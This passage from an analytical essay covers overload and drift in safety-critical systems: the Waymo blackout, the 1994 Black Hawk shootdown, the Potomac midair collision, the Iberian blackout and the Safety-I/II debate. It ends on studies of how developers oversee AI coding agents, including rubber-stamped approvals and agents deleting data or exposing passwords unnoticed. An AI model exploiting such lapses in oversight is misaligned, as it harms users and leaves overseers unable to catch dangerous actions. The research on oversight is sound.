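| 1 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 23.3 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 26.9 | 4.2 |
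| 4 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 35.9 | 0 |

The team resolves more than usual after the smaller burst and recovers. After the larger one, it collapses within four minutes, even though the burst is over. In Rudolph and Repenning's own simulation, the system absorbed a 100% increase in arrivals lasting one minute but collapsed after a 120% increase of the same length.

A team that is already busy can absorb a much smaller burst of interruptions. In the worked example, a team receiving 8 interruptions a minute can absorb a burst of about 16. At 10 a minute this falls to 10, and at 11 to between 4 and 5. Rudolph and Repenning ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation in the interruptions, and the average time to collapse fell steeply as variation rose. Even at the lowest level, one run could last 78 minutes and another 15,000, depending on how the interruptions bunched.

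This is a second reason warnings come late. Until the tipping point, working harder succeeds, so people learn that they can always take on a little more. A manager who counts resolved problems may even see an improvement. Rudolph and Repenning suggest looking for a backlog that keeps growing while output first rises and then falls.

They also question the common advice to step back and rethink. Rethinking takes time, and the backlog grows while people do it. It helps when nobody knows what to do, but if the trouble is too much work, people may do better to follow a rule they set beforehand. Climbers on Everest, for instance, agree in advance on a time to turn round, because altitude will impair their judgement.

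Reducing arrivals also works if it happens early. In the worked example, halving arrivals two minutes after the larger burst would rescue the team, but halving them after three minutes would be too late. Rudolph and Repenning interpret an overloaded night on an aircraft carrier as a case of reducing arrivals. The crew sent one faulty aircraft to land ashore. It ran out of fuel and its pilots ejected, at a cost of at least $38 million, but the other aircraft landed safely. Nobody knows whether they would have landed safely without the diversion.

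The tipping point depends on the falling part of the curve. That part comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which psychologists derived from experiments that gave mice electric shocks in a maze. Critics doubt that the law applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning reply that the evidence is stronger for urgent tasks, and that many experiments show people giving fewer correct responses once information arrives too fast. This supports the shape of the curve for individuals under time pressure, but it doesn't show where an organisation's tipping point lies. Rudolph and Repenning also built the model from accident studies and didn't test it on new cases.

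### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

David Woods made a more general claim in his 2018 theory of graceful extensibility. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when events push a system past its limits, and its opposite is brittleness, or sudden failure at the limit. Woods set out the theory in ten statements he called proto-theorems. He argues that every person, team or organisation can adapt only within a finite range, and that surprises will keep falling outside it. Each therefore risks saturation, or running out of capacity to adapt, at some point. None can hold enough reserve alone, so each needs neighbours who will notice the risk and lend it some of theirs.

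Woods also claims that a unit near saturation works differently from one with capacity to spare. An organisation can therefore become more efficient on ordinary days but less able to extend its capacity on bad ones.

Some of these claims are much better supported than others. The claim that capacity is finite hardly needs testing. Laboratory experiments on overload and Sperandio's studies of air traffic controllers both support the claim that people work differently near their limits. The evidence that neighbours can extend a team's range comes mainly from cases without comparison groups, such as the software company whose experienced engineers took turns helping other teams with their worst incidents. The queue arithmetic makes a trade-off between everyday efficiency and the ability to stretch plausible, but testing it requires measuring the same organisations over time. Nobody appears to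 have tested the ten statements together, and researchers would first need to agree on how to measure how much room to adapt a team has left.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in the city, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the reply.

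Three days later, Waymo explained in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. The confirmations had worked in smaller outages. This time, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that replies fell behind. The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but the blackout made cars all over the city need help at the same time.

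*Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo cited trade secrets at a regulatory conference in January and refused to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed some figures in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

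The city gave its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the emergency management, fire and police departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble at first |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
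| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
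| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Reports peaked after the suspension, as one would expect from a backlog. Cars already on the street still had to park or return to a depot, often past more dark signals.

### Effects on the emergency services

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked city buses or other transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. In all, the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city believes the true number was higher, because staff were too busy to record everything.

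The blackout had also increased the city's own workload. Emergency operators received 3,978 calls, compared with a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department received 58% more calls than usual. During this surge, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold because Waymo was short of staff. One call lasted 53 minutes.

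SFMTA reports that on 8 June 2025 dispatchers called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response, and that Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text. Despite this warning, the mayor again had to contact the company himself in December.

### Too few staff, or something else

On 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised at a hearing held by San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators. It said a surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its hotline. According to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 instances. Waymo wouldn't disclose how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had for each car. However, CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo revealed it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its whole fleet. That fleet had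 more than 2,500 vehicles in December, which would be about 36 for each worker.

Such a group could fall behind quickly even if demand were only 7% above capacity. As an invented example, suppose each of the 70 workers answers one request a minute and 75 requests arrive each minute. The backlog grows by 5 a minute. After 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension, 275 cars are waiting and the last will wait about four minutes. A waiting car sends no new requests, which limits the backlog, but it can block other cars that then need help.

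Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. The queue arithmetic and Rudolph and Repenning's model both support acting early, but stopping at the first dark signal would have stranded passengers during many small outages that the cars could handle.

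In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed Waymo cars blocking one another. Workers clearing such a jam need to release the front car first, but a system that treats every car separately may not show them which car that is.

Lost communications are another possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News said cars had lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing attributes the slow replies to the volume of requests and doesn't mention a loss of contact. The difference matters because adding remote staff doesn't help cars that have lost contact.

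The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that the company had left out the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars stalled at dark signals. An analyst would need these figures to tell whether this was an ordinary queue or something closer to Rudolph and Repenning's collapse. In an ordinary queue, the workers answering requests would have kept a steady rate as the backlog grew, whereas in a collapse their rate would have fallen.

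### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, it described a system for prioritising problems and more training for its hotline staff. One of its managers told KTVU (*Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*) that a line to the city would now always be open during large events.

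When the cars make fewer requests for help, they decide more for themselves. That is safe only if they judge junctions well when the traffic lights are out, and the taxi drivers' alliance cited onlookers who had seen Waymo cars drive through some without stopping. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants more help available instead. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The city asked the state to make companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and test those plans with local agencies.

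The improvements mainly address blackouts, but other events can also leave many cars needing help at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie asked for statewide standards, citing reports that the manual overrides, which let emergency workers move a car themselves, had not worked as designed. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that later that month a federal lawmaker proposed standards to stop driverless taxis from blocking emergency workers.

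## How reasonable local adjustments add up to an accident

The remote workers in San Francisco fell behind because too many cars needed help at once. Accidents can also happen on an ordinary evening with enough staff on duty, when several adjustments that made sense to the people who made them combine badly. This can come about in three ways:

- Practice drifts away from the rules while nothing goes wrong, until the altered version is normal.
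- Groups work at cross-purposes, each solving its own problem in a way that makes another group's problem worse.
- People keep using a response that once worked, although the conditions that made it safe have changed.

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* lists working at cross-purposes, relying on outdated responses and collapsing suddenly under load as ways that adaptive systems fail. Drift is close to Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary, but an American army officer wrote the best-known study of how it led to a particular accident.

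### Practical drift over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters.

Lieutenant Colonel Scott Snook, who had a doctorate in organisational behaviour and had himself been a victim of friendly fire, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He explained it by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In his account this happens in four stages:

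1. Planners write strict rules for a situation in which all the units depend closely on one another. In northern Iraq, for example, fighters had to check the zone before any other aircraft entered it.
2. The operation begins, and on most days the units hardly affect one another. The rules seem to cost more time than they are worth.
3. Each unit adapts the rules to its own tasks. The helicopter crews often entered the zone before the fighters and stayed on a different radio frequency. This caused no disaster for about three years.
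4. One day the units do depend on one another. Each follows its own version of the rules but expects the others to follow the original.

On the morning of the accident, the fighter pilots expected an empty zone. According to the encyclopaedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the operation's staff had never set up a procedure for telling the air force planners about helicopter missions. The daily flight schedule therefore lacked the details, and The National Interest's *Tragedy* gives this as the reason the AWACS controller didn't pass them on. The pilots found two helicopters on radar, failed to identify them electronically and reported this twice. According to The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*, the AWACS crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots. The pilots flew past for a closer look, mistook the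 Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired.

Drift explains why so many safeguards were missing at once. Each unit had loosened its own part of the arrangement and had no particular reason to ask whether the others had done the same. Drift doesn't explain why the pilots misidentified the helicopters by eye, or why the AWACS crew stayed silent about something they knew. A single case also can't show how often drift leads to an accident.

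### How Washington's controllers kept traffic moving

Reagan National Airport in Washington stands beside the Potomac River, and helicopters used to fly past it along a charted route called Route 4. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying south along the route collided with a regional jet that was about to land on runway 33. All 67 people in the two aircraft died.

The helicopter route dated from 1986. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, that no procedure had ever separated the route from the approach to runway 33. Controllers had to keep the aircraft apart each time. Normally, they had to keep a helicopter and a jet at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see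 the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies.

This suited everyone because controllers had less to do, helicopters didn't have to wait, and jets kept landing. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) quotes a former manager as saying that the tower relied on pilots to do this "99% of the time".

Pilots and controllers both began to take the sighting for granted, relying on someone else to do the check properly. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight 15 to 20 seconds before he saw it, because he knew where it was and might otherwise have to wait. In November 2024, inspectors heard a controller tell arriving jets that a helicopter crew had them in sight before the crew had said so.

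The tower also saved effort by letting one controller handle both the runway traffic and the helicopters. Some controllers preferred this because they could follow all the traffic themselves and didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. Others said it divided their attention. The written policy on combining the two jobs changed.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The policy says the helicopter position "must be open" |
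| February 2020 | Inspectors find that staff have combined the positions without logging it, which the rules required |
| 2023 | The position "must normally" be separate, and in June the tower stops requiring staff to log when they combine it |
| June 2024 | The position "should normally" be separate, and staff no longer have to log why they combine it |

In Iraq, practice had moved away from the written rules, whereas in Washington the rules changed to match the practice. An inspector comparing Washington's rules with its practice would therefore have found fewer discrepancies in 2025 than in 2020, although the arrangement was no safer.

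When the accident happened, the positions had been combined for more than five hours, since 3:40 p.m. They had been separate for only about 80 minutes that day. The supervisor considered this standard, and he had enough staff to separate them. Investigators couldn't establish why an earlier supervisor had combined them, because nobody had to write it down.

### The last twenty minutes

Homendy reports in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller was responsible for between 7 and 12 aircraft over the last 20 minutes before the collision. When the number reached 10, 10 to 15 minutes before it, he felt "a little overwhelmed" and thought about asking for a second controller. Then a helicopter left the area and he decided he could manage. If two more aircraft had arrived, he would have asked for help.

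About 90 seconds before the collision, the number of aircraft the controller was handling rose to 12. If the two positions had been separate, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and another five helicopters. He and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes, about one every four seconds, which left little time to ask for help.

By then the controller had asked the jet to switch from runway 1 to runway 33, a common way to make room for departures. The crew agreed, which meant they would turn and cross the river to land. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was circling to runway 33, but interference blocked the word "circling". The helicopter's instructor said he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, but five aeroplanes were approaching in the dark and he may have been looking at a different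 one.

Twenty-six seconds before the collision, an alarm warned the controller of a conflict. Such alarms were common at this airport, even for aircraft already moving apart, and sounded the same however serious the danger was. He asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked most of the instruction. The jet's crew never received a warning from him. NTSB's *Human Performance Operations Presentation* (2026) points out that they also couldn't hear the helicopter, because it was on another frequency.

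Wilson (2026), who led the NTSB's work on the controllers' performance, thought the danger was harder to notice because visual separation had repeatedly worked, and the controller expected it to work again. The NTSB still faulted him for not giving a standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn or climb, which could have given either crew a chance to avoid the collision. It also found that his assistant should have been watching the aircraft rather than writing notes, and that the supervisor was probably less alert after more than two hours in that position without a break.

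### The probable cause

The controllers' adjustments are only one part of the cause. In NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the investigators begin with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its control towers. They found these causes:

- The FAA placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path.
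- The FAA didn't regularly review helicopter routes and the available data.
- The FAA didn't act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a midair collision near the airport.
- The air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic flowing, without allowing for the limits of what pilots can see and avoid.
- The helicopter crew didn't keep effective visual separation from the jet.
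- The tower team lost track of the situation and performed worse because the combined positions created a high workload and nobody had a process for assessing risks as they arose. The team put duties in the wrong order, gave inadequate information about traffic and issued no safety alerts.
- The Army didn't make sure its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong, and the crew flew above the route's maximum height.

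Five other factors contributed:

- The warning systems on both aircraft couldn't alert the crews effectively.
- The airport accepted more arrivals than it could sustain, while traffic grew, the mix of aircraft changed and airlines bunched their flights. This regularly strained the tower.
- The Army lacked a complete safety management system, which should have picked up helicopters flying too high.
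- The FAA hadn't carried out earlier NTSB recommendations, including one for equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic, or fully followed its own safety management system.
- The FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations didn't share and analyse safety data effectively.

Controllers had tried to change the route before they went back to coping with it. After a helicopter and an aeroplane nearly collided in the same place in 2013, tower staff formed a working group and proposed moving or removing Route 4. The FAA did neither, and it also rejected the group's request to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart.

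### An arrival rate for an older fleet

The airport's arrival rate was a response that became outdated. The tower accepted 36 arrivals an hour in good weather when traffic was landing towards the north. When the FAA reviewed the rate in 2014, many of the arrivals were small regional jets and propeller aircraft that could use the shorter runways. Airlines then replaced them with larger aircraft, so more traffic had to use the main runway, but the rate stayed the same.

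In May 2023, the regional approach control centre, which guides aircraft until they are about five miles from the airport, asked to reduce the rate to 32. The tower's operations manager said that district managers considered this "too political" and told staff to drop it. Less than a month after the accident, the FAA cut the rate to 30.

Comparing practice with the rules would have missed this problem, because the tower was following the official rate. To catch such problems, someone has to record what a rule assumes, such as the size of the aircraft, and check whether it is still true. Visual separation had a similar weakness. The Army instructor said crews could spot aircraft lined up for runway 1 from far away, but had more trouble keeping sight of one circling to runway 33. Visual separation was therefore less reliable whenever a controller used runway 33 to relieve the main runway.

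### Working at cross-purposes

That use of runway 33 also came partly from a conflict between controllers in the tower and those at the approach centre. The tower wanted arrivals at least four miles apart so that aircraft could take off between them. The approach centre had little airspace in which to hold aircraft back and often delivered them closer together. On the night of the accident, 9 of the 16 arrivals after 8:15 p.m. were less than four miles apart at the runway. The tower made room by sending some aircraft to runway 33, across the helicopter route, which left the helicopter crews to deal with the result of both groups' adjustments.

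The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 at first looks like another example. Power engineer Janusz Bialek estimates in *Iberian blackout* (2026) that it affected 55 million people, and he attributes it directly to an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage. That morning, power and voltage on the network began to swing back and forth. According to Power Peak Digest, operators reduced exports to France, connected more lines in southern Spain and changed how a cable link to France worked.

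The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, confirms that these measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because they left lines carrying less power. Operators had also disconnected reactors, coils that lower the voltage, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. The operators had to reconnect the reactors by hand and ran out of time. At 12:32 p.m., about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Generators then began to disconnect because the voltage was too high, and Spain lost about 2,000 megawatts in three steps within about 20 seconds.

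However, the French and Spanish operators were following a shared protocol, and although their actions had a side effect, the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards. The generators came closer to working at cross-purposes. Each disconnected to protect itself, but it had been helping to hold the voltage down, so disconnecting raised the voltage for the rest. ENTSO-E found that many of the protection settings broke the requirements or didn't suit the network. Even so, these disconnections were triggered by automatic settings rather than by people adjusting to one another.

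*Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes a hospital intensive care unit that delayed or refused emergency patients until the emergency department had finished tests or treatment. The unit may have been responding to a policy of one nurse per patient. Holding patients back protected the unit's nurses but kept very sick patients in the emergency department, where they took up staff and space. Another emergency department, faced with similar delays, moved admitted patients into the corridors of other wards without asking. Emergency departments can also turn ambulances away, which sends the problem to other hospitals.

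The effect on patients depends on the tactic. Stephens and colleagues cite research in which critically ill patients did worse when their transfer to intensive care was delayed, and another study in which patients who were moved to ward corridors did no worse. So defensive moves aren't always harmful, and a move that annoys another ward may be better for the patient than waiting.

One emergency department set aside one of its five treatment areas for admitted patients, and the wards supplied the nurses. This compromise probably required someone who could see what each side stood to gain.

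### The argument over ordinary success

Most of these adjustments worked nearly every time. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015), a white paper about healthcare, Erik Hollnagel, Robert Wears and Jeffrey Braithwaite drew a general lesson from this kind of pattern. They use the name Safety-I for the traditional aim of having as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II aims to have as many things as possible go right. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

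1. People constantly adjust to conditions, and the same adjustments produce both success and failure.
2. Successes greatly outnumber failures. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 times, it goes right 9,999 times.
3. Organisations should therefore study how ordinary work succeeds as well as investigating failures.

The first premise fits visual separation, which controllers used on thousands of safe evenings as well as the fatal one. It fits radio interference and an inaccurate altimeter less well, because neither is an adjustment. The word "same" also leaves out differences that matter, such as a circling jet, darkness and 12 aircraft on one controller's list. If a researcher looked only at successes, she would find visual separation in nearly all of them and might recommend more of it. To learn which conditions make it dangerous, she has to compare good outcomes with bad ones, or at least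 comfortable successes with narrow ones.

The second premise is true, but many successes may provide little information about the risk of a rare disaster. Route 4 operated for about 38 years before this collision. If the true rate had been one collision every 13 years, there would still have been about a 5% chance of going 38 years without one. That record therefore couldn't rule out a fairly high risk, even if traffic had never changed.

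Measuring how close the successes came to failure is more useful. Between 1988 and 2024, pilots and others filed only 33 reports of close calls near the airport with one national reporting scheme, fewer than one a year. But in March 2025 the NTSB reported 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. On 85 of these, more than two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The definitions differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the evidence was in the records of ordinary flights, which is the best argument for the white paper's conclusion.

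### Leveson's reply

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the argument. She called Safety-I a caricature, because safety engineers in aerospace and defence have spent decades analysing how systems should work and designing out hazards before anyone gets hurt. She argued that safety depends on controlling hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, and that this should be done mainly through design. She also wants designers to leave people room to respond to surprises rather than require rigid obedience to rules.

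Her first point is fair about the industries she knows best, but it is weaker as a reply to a paper about healthcare, where managers have relied heavily on incident reports and investigations. The two sides are partly describing different workplaces. An industry can also have the right methods and not use them. In the Washington case, the FAA had a safety management system that should have found the danger, and the NTSB blamed the agency for not following it.

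The Washington evidence strongly supports her second point. The NTSB calculated in 2025 that a helicopter at Route 4's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a jet on its normal descent to runway 33. No controller could make that margin safe by working harder. In March 2025 the FAA closed that part of the route, as it could have done after the near miss in 2013, so pilots there no longer had to spot one another.

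Designers can only control hazards that someone recognises, though, and controls weaken with use. In Spain, the measures against oscillation were themselves a control, and the blackout was the first of its kind in Europe. In Washington, having a separate helicopter controller was another control, and the tower relaxed it in stages. Leveson's own methods include monitoring whether the assumptions behind a control still hold. That requires someone to watch ordinary work, which is much of what Hollnagel and his colleagues want.

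The remaining dispute is about what to do after finding that people are coping with a weakness. A Safety-II manager might first try to support the coping, for example by giving controllers more staff or better practice. Leveson would first ask whether a redesign could make the coping unnecessary. When a cheap redesign exists, as with Route 4, her order seems better. But a hospital can't prevent several emergencies from arriving at once, so it needs people who can adjust.

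### What interventions have achieved

Few studies have tested whether learning from ordinary success prevents harm. A systematic review by Iflaifel and colleagues (2020) found that most research on resilient healthcare was qualitative. Qualitative studies can explain how staff adapt but can't show that a programme made patients safer. In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (2022), Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, acknowledged that hospitals were struggling to put it into practice.

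Some older programmes tested something similar without calling it Safety-II. In 1996, Continental Airlines put observers in its cockpits on ordinary flights, then trained crews to deal with the problems they had seen. When it repeated the observations in 2000, it reported far fewer checklist errors and unstable approaches. The programme had no comparison group. Both sides could claim the result, because the airline had studied normal work, as Safety-II recommends, but had used the findings to reduce errors, as safety specialists have always tried to do.

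In 2006, Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues compared practices at 365 American hospitals to learn why some opened heart attack patients' blocked arteries faster than others. A national campaign then spread the faster hospitals' practices. Menees and colleagues (2013) found that the median time from arrival to treatment fell from 83 minutes to 67 over about three years, but the in-hospital death rate barely changed, from 4.8% to 4.7%. A later analysis suggested that the mix of patients receiving the treatment had changed over time, which may have hidden a benefit. Hospitals can evidently copy practices that speed up treatment elsewhere, but faster treatment doesn't guarantee a measurable improvement in survival.

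The evidence for design controls is stronger, at least for simple hazards. Sweden began requiring protective frames on new tractors in 1959. Between 1957 and 1990, deaths from overturning tractors fell from about 17 to 0.3 per 100,000 tractors. Other changes in farming may have helped, but the fall is very large, and a frame protects a tired driver as well as an alert one. This is weaker evidence for design controls in a control tower, where no single physical safeguard can cover the whole operation.

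The evidence for STPA, Leveson's own method of finding hazards, is weaker. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared it with an older method that examines how each component could fail, applying both to the same collision avoidance system for cars. The two methods found mostly the same types of hazard. The study covered only one system and counted hazards identified by analysis rather than accidents.

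Accidents are too rare to serve as the measure in most trials, so an air traffic authority could instead measure how often aircraft come too close to each other. It could introduce regular observation of ordinary work at some towers a year before others, redesign routes in the same staggered way, and then compare the rates using flight records rather than voluntary reports.

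## How developers adjust their supervision of AI coding agents

Air traffic controllers in Washington granted visual separation so routinely that they and the pilots came to assume the pilot had seen the other aircraft. Developers who supervise AI coding agents also answer routine requests from the agents all day, and many stop looking closely at each one. Software companies can log every request and reply, so researchers have far more data on this change than on any control tower or hospital ward.

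A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and takes actions on a developer's behalf. If a developer asks it to add discount codes to an online shop, it might read the existing files, propose a plan, edit six of them, install a package from the internet and run tests. The developer can set limits beforehand, approve or refuse each action, watch the agent, interrupt it, or review the finished code.

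These checks guard against different harms. Code review usually means reading a diff, which shows the lines that changed. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data with a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without changing any code. Protection against these harms depends on limits set beforehand or on action approval, in which a person allows or refuses what the agent asks to do.

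### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with fully automatic approval, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

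The two measures have different units, turns and sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A session typically contains about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If interruptions were independent of one another, the share of four-turn sessions with at least one interruption would rise with experience from 19% to 31%. Even so, experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that these users "don't intervene much more often".

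Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise agents. Newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users resemble the air traffic controllers who changed their method as traffic grew.

The figures don't show whether the people who moved to automatic approval were also the ones who interrupted more. The move could account for the whole increase in interruptions only if users interrupted about 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. This calculation assumes that new and experienced users interrupt at the same rate under each kind of approval, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Anthropic could check the gap in its own records. If it were smaller, something else must have changed too.

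### Different users and harder tasks

The simplest alternative explanation is that some people always wanted automatic approval but took a while to find the setting. Anthropic accepts that this may explain part of the rise.

The people who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The study included only those who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so they must have averaged nearly five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. Following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th would show how much each person changed.

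Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions shows how much such differences can matter. When Claude rated the user as an expert at the task, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for a novice. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. The total difference was about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

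Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. In the February study, users interrupted more often when the task was more complex. On Anthropic's service for other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Harder tasks could raise both automatic approval and interruptions even if users hadn't changed their strategy. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would test this.

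People sometimes intervene less as they come to rely on an agent more. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more reliable agent needs less correcting, so a low intervention rate can mean either that the agent is working well or that the user isn't watching it closely.

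### Waning attention

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates measure different judgements.

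An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

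Each tester saw one such command, so the fall comes from comparing different people. Unless the command's timing was random, testers who saw it after answering 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so developers may do better on real projects, but approving a request clearly doesn't mean that someone has reviewed it.

Waning attention could explain the growth of automatic approval, since developers who no longer read approval requests lose little protection by switching them off, but it doesn't explain why interruptions increased. Interruptions aren't always a sign of vigilance, though. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

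Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. They stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers therefore seem to interrupt mainly to steer the agent. Interrupting is a poor substitute for approving commands before they run when a command can delete a database before anyone has read it.

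A change of strategy remains a plausible explanation for part of Anthropic's figures, but it depends on experienced users actually watching the agent.

### Intermittent watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight.

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
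|---|---|---|
| Control beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some never changed its default settings |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail it needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at logs or noticed a run taking unusually long | The agent's explanations could be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed |
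| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | They hadn't written the code, and each fix meant reviewing it again |

The developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked. Dhanorkar and her colleagues suggest this was because the developers assigned small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Assigning small tasks makes sense as a way to save attention, because small changes are also easier to review.

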